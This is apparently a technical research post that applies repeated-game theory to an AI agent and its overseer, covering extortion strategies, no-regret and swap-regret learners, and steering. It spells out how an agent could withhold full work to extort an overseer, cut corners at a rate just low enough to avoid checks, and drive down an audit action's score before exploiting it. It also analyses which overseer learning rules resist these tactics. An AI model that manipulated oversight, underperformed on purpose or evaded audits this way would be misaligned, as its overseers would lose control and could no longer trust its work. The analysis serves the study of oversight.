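Noise is a greater problem in games that may end. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) derives thresholds that account for both noise and the chance of ending, and finds that as errors become more common, the agent needs a higher λ and can enforce fewer payoff lines.

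### Taking turns

Extortion is easier when the agent sees the overseer's decision before acting, and in practice an overseer often grants permission before the work begins. To extort by a factor of 3, the agent can work fully with probability 7/11 whenever it has latitude and never otherwise. In each period with latitude, the agent's expected gain is 30/11 and the overseer's is 10/11. Without latitude, neither gains anything. Because the three-to-one ratio holds within every period, the agent needs no memory or minimum horizon, as long as it can commit to the rule.

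The overseer might instead inspect each period's work before deciding how much latitude to give the agent. The agent's original strategy is still effective in this case, because its switches between actions balance out regardless of how each outcome came about.

### More actions and unequal stakes

Dimou and McAvoy also analyze a game in which each player can contribute nothing, make a small contribution that costs 1 and gives the other player 3, or make a large one that costs 2.5 and gives 4. Each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the other player's. When payoffs have this form, the agent needs to react only to the other player's last action. The minimum λ is the most that the other player can shift the combination, divided by the most that the agent can.

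If only the small contribution were available, an agent with an extortion factor of 3 could shift the combination by 10 points and the other player could shift it by 6, so the minimum λ would be 6/10, or 0.6. When both players can also make the large contribution, the shifts are 14.5 and 11.5 points, and the minimum λ rises to 0.79. The average length of interaction that the agent needs rises from 2.5 periods to 4.8.

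Unequal stakes can give one player a power that the other lacks. In another example, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1, but the first player's cooperation adds 3 to the second's score, while the second's adds only 2 to the first's. Cooperation by the first player therefore changes the difference between their scores by 4, and cooperation by the second changes it by 3. As a result, the first player can enforce equal scores whenever λ is at least 3/4, but the second cannot do so in a game of any length.

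Extortion can fail in economic competition. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025) studies strategies that switch between two levels of output. With such a strategy, a firm can guarantee itself the average profit of its rivals, but it cannot extort them or fix their profits.

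If the baseline is zero profit, a firm cannot extort a rival that floods the market until the price falls to zero. Every firm then loses its production costs, and the extorting firm would have to lose a multiple of what its rival loses, but it cannot produce enough to do that. The proof covers only strategies with two output levels, though the authors expect the result to hold more widely.

The number of opponents matters too. In the simulations, a firm that equalized profits led a single adaptive rival to restrict its output, which raised both firms' profits. Two adaptive rivals did not restrict theirs, and each earned about 0.040 instead of the 0.050 they could have had if both had done so. The strategy controls only the rivals' average profit, and each rival could gain at the other's expense. An agent that answers to several overseers could face the same limit.

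### Payoffs that change or stay hidden

An agent's tasks may also vary in importance from one period to the next. Nakamura and Ueda (2026), in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, consider a game that alternates between two sets of payoffs whose average is a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. They prove that a strategy for equalizing the players' scores does not always exist, and that tit for tat does not always equalize them.

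For example, suppose the payoff for defecting alone is 4 for the overseer and 6 for the agent in odd periods, and the reverse in even periods. The other payoffs remain 3, 1 and 0. The agent plays tit for tat, and the overseer repeats a cycle of granting latitude, withholding it twice and granting it again.

| Period | Agent | Overseer | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full work | Grants | 3 | 3 |
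| 2 | Full work | Withholds | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | Partial work | Withholds | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Partial work | Grants | 4 | 0 |

The overseer averages 2.5 and the agent 2. They take turns defecting alone, which yields 6 on the overseer's turns but only 4 on the agent's.

The overseer may also have losses that the agent cannot see. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) prove in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* that zero-determinant strategies no longer exist when each player privately favors cooperation or defection and loses points for acting against that preference. They instead propose strategies that keep a combination of the scores above or below zero, provided that the losses from cooperating unwillingly and defecting unwillingly differ by enough.

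In one example these costs are 0.01 and 2, and the strategy kept the other player's score below 1 against 10,000 randomly chosen opponents. But against an opponent that always cooperates, and favors cooperating, the strategy cooperates in about 34% of rounds and the opponent averages 1.01. The theorem needs a difference in costs that depends on how the opponent behaves, so an agent could not count on the bound in advance.

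### What the oversight case requires

To enforce an extortion factor of 3 in the oversight example, the agent needs the following:

- Its work must be able to move the overseer's payoff both ways. Full work gives the overseer 3 or 5, and partial work gives it 0 or 1. Suppose instead that an overseer that withholds latitude also repairs any bad work, so that it gets 2 and the agent gets 1 whatever the agent does. Partial work would then leave the agent 3 points short instead of level, and the original relation would be out of reach. The agent could still demand three times the overseer's gain over 2, but its best score would fall from 3.73 to 3.18.
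- The overseer must have no further option that breaks the relation, such as suspending the agent for a period at a payoff of 0 to both.
- The relationship must last at least 3.25 periods on average, unless the agent learns whether it has latitude before it starts work.
- The agent must be able to tell reliably whether it had latitude.
- It must know the overseer's payoffs, including any private costs and any changes from one period to the next.

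This control works even if the overseer does not prefer to withhold latitude from an honest agent. Suppose the overseer's payoff for doing so were 2 instead of 5, so that the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Full work without latitude would still leave the agent 4 points short of the three-to-one relation, so the agent could still enforce it. An overseer that always granted latitude would average 1.91 to the agent's 3.73, as before.

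## Does a learning overseer give in to a fixed extortionate strategy?

An agent can meet every condition for enforcing an extortionate relation and still earn only 1 per period. The strategy fixes how the two scores are related, but the overseer determines how high they are. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) reports a tournament modeled on Stewart and Plotkin's. EXTORT-2 again did badly, tying with constant defection for the lowest average score, 0.45 per round in a game where mutual cooperation earns each player 2. Unlike most of the opponents there, an overseer that learns might discover that it earns more by cooperating.

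### Why cooperation pays a learner

When a payoff-climbing learner plays against an extortionate agent, each small step that raises the learner's score raises the agent's by χ times as much. If χ is 3, an overseer that improves its average from 1.2 to 1.3 lifts the agent's from 1.6 to 1.9. The unequal split does not deter the learner because it ignores the agent's share.

Full cooperation gives the overseer its highest possible score, but an overseer that learns in small steps might not reach it. It could stop at a lower peak, where every small change lowers its score. Constant refusal, where both sides earn 1, is the obvious candidate.

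If a memory-one overseer always withholds latitude and the agent has stopped working fully, every period has the same outcome, with neither latitude nor full work. Small changes to the overseer's probabilities of granting latitude after the other three outcomes then have no effect. The only change that matters is to grant latitude occasionally after a period with neither.

Suppose the overseer stops withholding for one period against the χ = 3 strategy, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and then withholds again. It earns 0 instead of 1 in that period. The agent returns to full work with probability 7/26 and, if it does, works fully for two periods on average, in each of which the overseer earns 5 instead of 1. The overseer's expected return is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points, which leaves a net gain of 1.15 after subtracting the point it gave up. The agent's expected net gain is 3.46, three times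 as much.

Press and Dyson give the general formula for how fast the overseer's long-run score rises with this probability, starting from constant refusal:

(T − S)(S + T − 2P) / [(P − S) + χ(T − P)]

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 15/(4χ + 1), which is positive for every extortion factor χ but falls from 1.67 at χ = 2 to 0.37 at χ = 10.

An isolated grant of latitude leads to a few periods in which exactly one side cooperates. The two sides together earn S + T in each of those periods, compared with 2P under mutual defection. Because the agent's gain is a positive multiple of the overseer's, both gain if S + T is greater than 2P and both lose if it is less.

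The condition fails if cooperating alone gives −4 points instead of 0. S + T is then 1, which is less than 2P, and the formula gives −0.53 at χ = 3. The overseer loses 5 points from an isolated grant and regains only 4.47 on average. It would average 1.78 if it always granted latitude, but a learner that starts by always refusing and accepts only small improvements stays at 1.

### Do all improving paths lead to cooperation?

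Press and Dyson simulated a learner facing an agent with an extortion factor of 5, in ten runs that differed in how easily the learner could change each of its four probabilities. In every run the agent reached its maximum score of 3.94 and the learner reached 1.59. They also tried many more runs and none got stuck, but they had no proof that a run never would.

Chen and Zinger (2014) prove in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that every adapting path leads to the highest scores the enforced line allows, wherever the learner starts. An adapting path is a smooth series of changes along which the learner's score always rises. It must not stop while improvement is still possible, and it must finish in a finite time. The theorem covers every prisoner's dilemma in which S + T lies between 2P and 2R, and every zero-determinant strategy under which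 the two scores rise together, including extortionate strategies, generous ones and tit for tat.

Chen and Zinger examine how the learner's long-run score changes as each of its four probabilities of cooperating rises. Apart from a positive multiplier, this rate of change is the product of two factors, each linear in each of the other three probabilities. Such a function has its extreme values where those probabilities are each 0 or 1, so they only had to check eight combinations for each factor. They found that raising any of the four probabilities never lowers the learner's score, and that raising at least one of them always increases it until it reaches its maximum.

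Against an extortionate agent, the learning overseer ends up with a strategy that always grants latitude after a period in which it granted latitude. This need not be unconditional cooperation, because the strategy could still withhold latitude after a period of withholding. But the overseer never withholds, so that part of the strategy no longer affects the outcome.

The agent therefore does not need to know the update rule of a payoff-climbing overseer. But its choice of strategy matters, because other harsh strategies can make the agent benefit from the overseer's mistakes. In one of Chen and Zinger's examples, the agent plays (1, 0, 1/10, 0). If an otherwise cooperative overseer withholds latitude once, the agent does partial work for an average of ten periods. The overseer loses 28 points from this lapse, and the agent gains 17. As the overseer learns to avoid such lapses, the agent's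 score falls.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the result to games in which later payoffs count for less. The extension also requires S + T to exceed 2P. In these games the learner also adjusts a fifth probability, for its opening move, and at first it can sometimes gain by opening less cooperatively. Once its responses to the agent have become cooperative, opening with cooperation also raises its payoff.

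The result can fail when the payoffs do not meet this condition. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) gives examples of prisoner's dilemmas that violate it, in which a self-interested learner stops at a local peak in its own score even though the agent enforces a line on which both scores rise together.

### Learning from limited experience

These theorems assume that the learner can tell exactly how a small change would affect its long-run score. A real overseer would have to estimate this from experience, which can easily mislead it. If an overseer that normally refuses latitude grants it once to the χ = 3 agent, the overseer loses a point and gets nothing back in 19 cases out of 26. The average gain is positive because the other 7 cases bring in an average of 8 extra points each. An overseer that tried this once and judged by the result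 would usually conclude that granting latitude lowers its score.

The table below shows how many such trials the overseer needs before its expected average gain is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. The calculation assumes that the agent stops half the time after a period in which it worked fully but got no latitude, as the χ = 3 strategy does.

| Extortion factor | Average net gain per trial | Chance that the agent does not respond | Trials needed |
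|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 67% | 36 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 73% | 64 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 79% | 138 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 83% | 434 |

A greedier agent is harder to learn from because it leaves the overseer a smaller gain to detect.

The agent can make learning easier by reacting more sharply. The strategy (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) enforces the same three-to-one line, but with it the agent responds to a grant more than half the time and then works fully for exactly one period, so the overseer needs about 12 trials. If the agent changed its behavior a tenth as readily as under the original χ = 3 strategy, it would respond to about one grant in 37 and then work fully for 20 periods on average, and the overseer would need about 1,000 trials.

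The overseer's own strategy can also make the benefit of cooperating hard to detect. Suppose the overseer always keeps granting latitude once it has started, but after each mutual refusal has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting. Its long-run average payoff against the χ = 3 agent is 1.91, the highest it can get. But if the two sides begin in mutual refusal, there is a 90% chance that each of the first 100 periods will yield a payoff of 1. An overseer that reviewed its strategy every 100 periods would probably see the same payoffs as from constant refusal.

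An extortionate agent never ends a run of mutual refusal itself, so it depends on the overseer to experiment. If the overseer keeps experimenting after it has learned to cooperate, both sides' payoffs fall only slightly. When it withholds latitude at random in one period out of twenty, its average payoff falls from 1.91 to 1.88 and the agent's from 3.73 to 3.63.

### Learners that look ahead and learners that do not

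In Q-learning, a standard machine learning method, the learner estimates the value of each move after each outcome. It updates an estimate using the payoff it just received plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. It can therefore discover, without calculating the effect of changing its whole strategy, that granting latitude now leads to better work later.

Hao and colleagues simulated a Q-learner against four fixed strategies, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. One strategy resembles tit for tat and keeps the two players' scores equal, while the other three confine the scores to a region rather than a line. Against the toughest, (5/7, 0, 1, 0), the learner's best response is always to cooperate, which earns it 1.33 per round and the fixed player 2.22. Both scores rose over time, but the fixed player's rose more. Against (0.3, 0, 1, 0), the learner's best response leads the players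 to take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and the game settled at an average of 1 each. Against (1, 0.1, 0.6, 0), the fixed player stayed ahead for a long time before both settled into mutual cooperation. The Q-learner thus moved toward whatever behavior the fixed strategy rewarded, which was not always steady cooperation.

A learner that considers only the current period's payoff behaves differently. The adaptive firms in the Cournot simulations by Ueda and colleagues learned this way, each changing one of its probabilities by 0.001 at a time and keeping the change if it raised that round's profit. A single adaptive firm learned restraint. The immediate payoffs explain this more simply than the compliance that Press and Dyson described, though the behavior looks similar. When the rival that equalized profits produced its usual amount, restraint earned the firm 0.0625 in the same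 round, compared with 0.0556 for producing more.

When both firms were adaptive, holding back no longer gave an immediate advantage. If one firm held back, the other earned 0.0625 by producing more and 0.0556 by holding back too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an overseer that used this learning rule would gradually shift toward withholding latitude, however generous or extortionate the agent's strategy was. A no-regret learner that compares how well each single action would have done against the agent's past moves would also favor withholding latitude.

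Whether the overseer gives in depends on its goal as well as its method. If it tried to raise the ratio of its score to the agent's, it would move away from cooperation, because with χ = 3 the ratio is 1 under mutual refusal and 0.51 under full cooperation.

### Who adapts faster

For extortion to work, the agent has to keep its strategy fixed while the overseer learns. This is hardest once the overseer has fully complied. At χ = 3, an agent that switched to constant partial work would immediately raise its payoff from 3.73 to 5, while the overseer's would fall from 1.91 to 0. An overseer that noticed would go back to withholding latitude, and both would then get 1. An agent that quickly adapts to increase its payoff would therefore tend to undo its extortion.

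Biologists have studied a similar effect between species. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), an early version of the 2013 paper by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, concludes that a host species can use extortion to enslave the organisms that live inside it. Extortion can emerge in the slower-adapting population because the faster one adjusts to it.

A fixed agent still has to wait for the overseer to learn, and it can lose a lot of payoff in the meantime. Suppose the overseer normally refuses and tries granting latitude about once every 100 periods. It would need about 6,500 periods to complete the 64 trials in the table for χ = 3, and the agent would average 1.03 per period during that time. Even if the overseer then switched to full cooperation at once, the agent would need another 17,600 periods to catch up with what steady mutual cooperation would have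 yielded. With an extortion factor of 10, the wait would be about 44,000 periods and the recovery about 77,000. A larger extortion factor gives the agent a higher payoff per period once the overseer complies, but in this case the agent takes far longer to overtake mutual cooperation.

Differences in learning speed can change the outcome when every player learns, even if none starts out as an extortionist. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulated populations whose members based each move only on the other player's last move. When all of them learned at the same rate, 0.2, they ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, they settled on a forgiving version of tit for tat and earned close to the most the group could achieve. Results from simulations in which every learner adapts equally fast may therefore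 not hold for learners in general. None of these players held a fixed strategy, so the result does not show how a learner responds to extortion.

If the overseer keeps its strategy fixed and the agent adapts, the overseer can gain the advantage. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies fixed strategies, including generous ones, against which an extortionist earns more by lowering its extortion factor toward 1. Against an overseer that uses a generous strategy with a factor of 2, an agent that demands a factor of 3 earns an average of 2.2 per round, while one that demands only an equal share (a factor of 1) earns an average of 3.

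## What does the agent gain by knowing the overseer's update rule?

An extortionate agent needs to know the overseer's payoffs, but it can enforce its chosen relation between their scores without knowing how the overseer learns. Knowing the update rule also allows steering, in which the agent chooses moves partly for their effect on what the overseer will do later. It can plan a sequence of these moves, including some that lose it points at first.

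Much of the theory of steering comes from computer scientists who study auctions, pricing and contracts. They call the agent the "optimizer" and the overseer the "learner", and they usually compare the agent's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it can get per round by committing to one mix of actions. Steering earns more than that against some standard learning rules but not against others, and some of the latter also make extortion useless in the prisoner's dilemma.

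### Three kinds of regret-based learner

Regret is the gap between what the overseer earned and what it would have earned by repeating its best single action against the same moves by the agent. If the agent plays aₜ and the overseer plays bₜ in period t, and u is the overseer's payoff, then after T periods

regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Whatever the agent does, a no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of periods, T, so its regret per period shrinks toward zero. A typical guarantee limits total regret to the order of √T. Ignoring constants, that is at most 100 points after 10,000 periods, or 0.01 per period.

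The best-known rule with this property is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The overseer keeps a score for each of its actions, the total that action would have earned so far against the agent's actual moves. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(η × score), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, an action that is 50 points ahead of another is about 148 times as likely to be picked.

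Multiplicative weights belongs to a wider class of rules that Deng and colleagues call mean-based. A rule is γ-mean-based if it chooses an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's score is more than γT behind another's. The rule is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as the game gets longer. An overseer using such a rule gives every past period equal weight, however long ago it was.

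Swap regret is a stricter measure. It looks separately at the periods in which the overseer chose each action and asks whether a different action would have done better in those periods:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where π is any rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. A no-swap-regret learner keeps this total growing more slowly than T too.

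### What the agent can count on

In the trust game described earlier, an agent works honestly or cuts corners, and an overseer trusts it or checks it. The overseer earns 1 for trusting an honest agent or checking one that cuts corners, and 0 otherwise. A trusted agent earns 2 if it is honest and 3 if it cuts corners. A checked agent earns 0 if it is honest and 1 if it cuts corners. The agent's Stackelberg value is 2.5, which it gets by being honest half the time.

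Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if the game is long enough. They assume the overseer has no action it could always replace without loss. The agent plays a mix of actions slightly different from the Stackelberg mix, so that the response it wants is strictly the best one for the overseer. Every other response then adds to the overseer's regret, so the no-regret guarantee limits how often the overseer can choose one.

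Suppose the agent is honest 60% of the time. Trusting earns the overseer 0.6 per period and checking earns it 0.4, so each check adds 0.2 to the overseer's regret. If that regret is at most 100 after 10,000 periods, the overseer has checked at most 500 times. The agent averages 2.4 when trusted and 0.4 when checked, so it gets at least 2.3 per period overall. Being honest only 51% of the time would earn the agent 2.49 when trusted, but each check would then add only 0.02 to the overseer's regret, so the same limit would allow 5,000 checks.

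The same paper gives three conditions, any one of which makes the Stackelberg value the most the agent can get in the long run. One is that the game is constant-sum. The agent's gain is then the overseer's loss, so the overseer's guarantee about its own score also limits the agent's score.

If the overseer has no swap regret, the agent can't do much better than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get by committing to a strategy in advance. No swap regret means that the overseer couldn't have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it chose it. Each action was therefore close to a best response to the agent's average mix of actions over the periods when the overseer chose it. In those periods, the agent did about as well as it would have by committing to that mix, so it got at most about its Stackelberg value.

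The last condition is that the overseer has only two actions, trusting and checking. It could instead have always trusted, always checked, or swapped the two in every round. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from always trusting and always checking, so a two-action learner with no regret also has no swap regret.

The trust game meets this last condition, so clever timing does not help the agent there. Suppose the agent is honest for the first half of the game and dishonest for the second. A mean-based overseer trusts it throughout, because the honest periods outweigh the dishonest ones until the end. The agent earns 2 per period in the first half and 3 in the second, for an average of 2.5. If it turns dishonest sooner, after a share h of the periods, the overseer starts checking after a share 2h and the agent averages only 1 + 3h.

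Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a learning rule non-manipulable if the agent can never do better by adapting over time than by repeating one mix of actions. The paper explains that, for a single learner, the no-regret rules with this property are exactly the no-swap-regret rules. An overseer may not be able to follow such a rule in every game. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) reports that when players have limited budgets, a learner cannot guarantee even ordinary low regret.

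Both results are weaker when the agent faces more than one overseer. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) constructs a three-player game in which two learners each earn 1 when their choices match and 0 when they don't. The third player's Stackelberg value is 0 even if the learners always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. But the learners can repeat a cycle of three outcomes that leaves neither with regret and gives the third player −1/3 per round. Overseers also lose some protection, since Collina and colleagues show that several overseers can each have no swap regret and still be open to manipulation as a group.

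### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

When the overseer has three actions, the agent can earn more by steering than by commitment. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the agent chooses the row and its payoff is listed first. In their version, the small payoff in the top left cell shrinks as the game gets longer, but here it is fixed at 0.1 to make the example easier to follow.

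| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the overseer plays Right. If the agent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the overseer's best response is Mid, which gives the agent −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the overseer does. Its Stackelberg value, the most it can average by committing to a strategy, is therefore 0.

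Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table shows the overseer's cumulative score for each action.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left and Right tie |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right tie |

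An overseer that always picked the action with the highest score would play Left for the first 550 rounds and Right for the remaining 450. The agent would earn nothing in the Left rounds and 2 in each Right round, for an average of 0.9 per round. As the small payoff shrinks and the game lengthens, the average approaches 1.

Against an overseer that uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent averages only about 0.73 over the 1,000 rounds, mostly because the overseer is slow to settle on Left at the start. This early loss matters less in a longer game.

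In the first half of the plan, the agent drives down Mid's score. We could think of Mid as an audit that wastes effort when the agent plays Top but catches the agent when it plays Bottom. After 500 rounds of Top, auditing has a score of −500. The agent then switches to Bottom, so auditing would be worthwhile in every remaining round, but its score takes another 500 rounds to recover, and the game is over by then.

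The overseer has no regret by the ordinary measure. It earned 50 points from Left in the first half and lost them in the next 50 rounds, for a total of 0, and playing Mid or Right in every round would have earned it no more than that. But in the 450 rounds when it chose Right, Mid would have earned it 450 points, so its swap regret is 450 and would grow in proportion to the length of the game.

The agent also has to know when the game will end. If the game went on and the agent kept playing Bottom, Mid would take the lead after round 1,000, and the agent would then lose 2 per round until its whole profit was gone by round 1,450. An agent that noticed in time could switch to playing Top slightly more than half the time, which would keep Right ahead and hold the agent's further losses close to zero. According to *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), Guruganesh and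 colleagues found that uncertainty about the horizon can similarly reduce an employer's advantage in contracts with a learning worker.

The effect also appears in auctions. According to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025), Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can extract the full value of the trade from a mean-based buyer. That is more than the seller could get from a strategic buyer.

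To find the best plan in general, Deng and colleagues treat the overseer's cumulative scores as a position on a map. Each mix of actions the agent can play moves the position in a fixed direction. Each region of the map contains the positions where one overseer action has the highest score. The agent chooses a route, and its payoff at each point depends on the mix it plays and the region it is in. Only the differences between scores matter, so the map for an overseer with three actions needs only two dimensions. The best route's payoff is the most that an agent with a plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner.

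### Why a no-regret overseer resists extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the oversight case, the overseer has only two actions, so a no-regret overseer limits the agent to its Stackelberg value of 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

Withholding latitude earns the overseer 2 points more than granting it when the agent works fully, and 1 point more when the agent does not. Each period in which the overseer grants latitude therefore adds 1 or 2 points to its regret for not having always withheld it.

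An overseer whose regret is at most 100 after 10,000 periods has granted latitude at most 100 times. The agent can earn 5 in each of those periods but no more than 1 in the others, so it averages at most 1.04 per period. This limit applies to an extortionate agent, a generous one and one that plans every move with full knowledge of the overseer's update rule.

An extortionate strategy gives the overseer a reason to cooperate, but ordinary regret doesn't account for this reason, because it holds the agent's moves fixed. Against the agent with an extortion factor of 3, an overseer that always grants latitude averages 1.91 per period. The agent works fully in 7/11 of periods, so withholding latitude against the same moves would have earned 3.55, a regret of 1.64 per period. But if the overseer always withheld latitude, the agent would stop working fully and the overseer would average 1.

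When both players minimize ordinary regret, they can get stuck with low payoffs. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two such players end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. Two players who used tit for tat would earn 0.6 each, but their ordinary regret would grow in proportion to the length of the game.

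A no-regret learner adapts in every period, but it learns to withhold latitude. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* is therefore too broad in describing the target of Press and Dyson's strategies as any co-player able to learn and adapt. An agent that knows the update rule can at least predict that the overseer will withhold latitude, and so avoid waiting thousands of periods for it to comply.

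### Regret that counts the agent's reactions

Extortion pays against an overseer that notices how the agent responds to it. Policy regret measures how well the overseer does this. It compares the overseer's earnings with what it would have earned by repeating one action from the start, including any change in the agent's behavior:

policy regret = max over b of Σ uₜ(b, …, b) − Σ uₜ(b₁, …, bₜ).

Here uₜ, the overseer's payoff in period t, depends on all of its choices so far, because the agent has reacted to them. The two measures give opposite verdicts on an overseer that faces the agent with an extortion factor of 3:

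| Overseer's behavior | Average score | Ordinary regret per period | Policy regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grants latitude | 1.91 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Always withholds latitude | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |

No overseer can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low against this agent, because low ordinary regret requires almost never granting latitude, while low policy regret requires averaging about 1.91, which an overseer can do only by granting latitude nearly always.

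*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that such conflicts exist, using a simpler example. If a player's previous two moves were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that move and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. Repeating one move forever is the best policy, but it produces high ordinary regret because in every round a different move would have earned twice as much.

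They also found that the conflict disappears for a wide class of learning rules. If both players use no-regret rules that change only slowly in response to recent moves, each also has low policy regret. An extortionate strategy is outside this class because it reacts sharply to the overseer's last move.

An overseer can turn an ordinary no-regret rule into one with low policy regret by holding each choice for a block of periods longer than the agent's memory and treating the block as a single round. The χ = 3 agent's memory has no strict cutoff, but the effect of the overseer's earlier choices fades within a few periods. With blocks of 100 periods, the overseer would average about 1.86 in a block where it grants latitude after withholding it in the previous block, and about 1.05 in a block where it withholds latitude after granting it. The overseer would soon learn to grant latitude, and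 the agent would receive its payoff of 3.73.

Looking further ahead thus makes the overseer more open to extortion in this game, but it also raises the overseer's payoff from 1 to 1.91 per period. A no-regret overseer that considers only single moves avoids the unequal split but forgoes that gain.

No learning rule can guarantee low policy regret against every possible agent. Suppose one agent works fully until the first time the overseer withholds latitude, and never works fully again. Another works fully forever if the overseer withholds latitude in the first period, and otherwise never works fully. The overseer has to make its first choice before it can tell the two apart, and if it chooses wrong, it loses at least 2 points per period for the rest of the game. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that policy regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game unless there are limits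 on how far back the players remember. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) uses a related measure, which compares the learner with the best strategy in a set instead of the best single action.

### What the agent has to find out

Deng and colleagues' results assume that the agent knows the overseer's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, examine the case where it knows only that the overseer is a no-regret learner. They construct two games that look the same to the agent and differ only in the overseer's payoffs. For any method the agent might use, there is a no-regret rule for the overseer that leaves the agent short of its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per period in one of the games.

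The agent's difficulty is learning which of the two games it is in. If it knew, it could steer the overseer in either one. A no-regret overseer can make some mistakes and still be no-regret, and it can use those mistakes to respond in ways that keep its payoffs hidden.

The agent needs only an approximate idea of the payoffs if it leaves a margin for error. In the trust game, suppose the agent is honest in a share 1/2 + m of periods and the overseer's total regret is at most f. The agent loses m points per period because of the margin, or mT over T periods. The overseer can check at most f/(2m) times, and the agent loses 2 points per check, so it loses at most f/m points to checks. The combined loss is at most mT + f/m, which is smallest when m = √(f/T), where it equals 2√(fT). With f = 100 and T = 10,000, the best margin is 0.1, which gives the 60% honesty of the earlier example.

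Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent with a good enough estimate of the payoffs can keep its loss to this order in general, and that it can't do much better against an arbitrary no-regret learner. The loss per period slowly approaches zero as the game gets longer. If the learner's regret grows as √T, making the game 100 times longer reduces the agent's loss per period only by a factor of about 3.

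If the agent knows something about the update rule, it can estimate how much honest work the overseer requires before trusting it. Suppose the overseer has two actions and always shifts toward the one that would have done better in the last round. In a version of the trust game, the overseer might trust the agent only if the share of honest work is above a level that the agent doesn't know. The agent can try a share of one half and see whether the overseer becomes more or less likely to trust it. If less likely, the level is above one half, so the agent tries three quarters next, and it keeps halving the remaining range in this way. After ten trials, the agent knows the level to within 0.001.

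If the agent knows the exact update formula and learning rate, it can infer a difference in the overseer's payoffs from each change in the overseer's behavior. Suppose the overseer uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, and one period of honest work multiplies its odds of trusting over checking by 1.105. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, trusting honest work must be worth 1 point more to the overseer than checking it. The agent can repeat this for each of its actions, and it can average over many periods if the updates are noisy.

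Both methods assume that the agent sees the overseer's probabilities. An agent that saw only the overseer's choices would need many more periods to estimate those probabilities.

Experimenting on a mean-based overseer takes a long time because old results keep affecting its choices. If trusting is 1,000 points ahead of checking in the overseer's record, the agent may have to cut corners for 1,000 periods to find out when the overseer starts to check. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) deals with this by having the agent make only small changes to its mix of actions. The method finds approximately the best mix among similar ones, though a very different mix might be better.

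*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has a simulator of the overseer. Without a simulator, the number of interactions needed to find a near-Stackelberg mix against some mean-based learners grows exponentially with the number of actions the agent has. In a large set of games, an accurate simulator reduces this to polynomial growth, even counting the interactions with the simulator. An agent with a copy of an automated overseer would have such a simulator.

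The agent takes a risk if it relies on an uncertain prediction of the overseer's payoffs. Handina and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can guarantee the agent both near-Stackelberg earnings when the prediction is accurate and low regret when it isn't.

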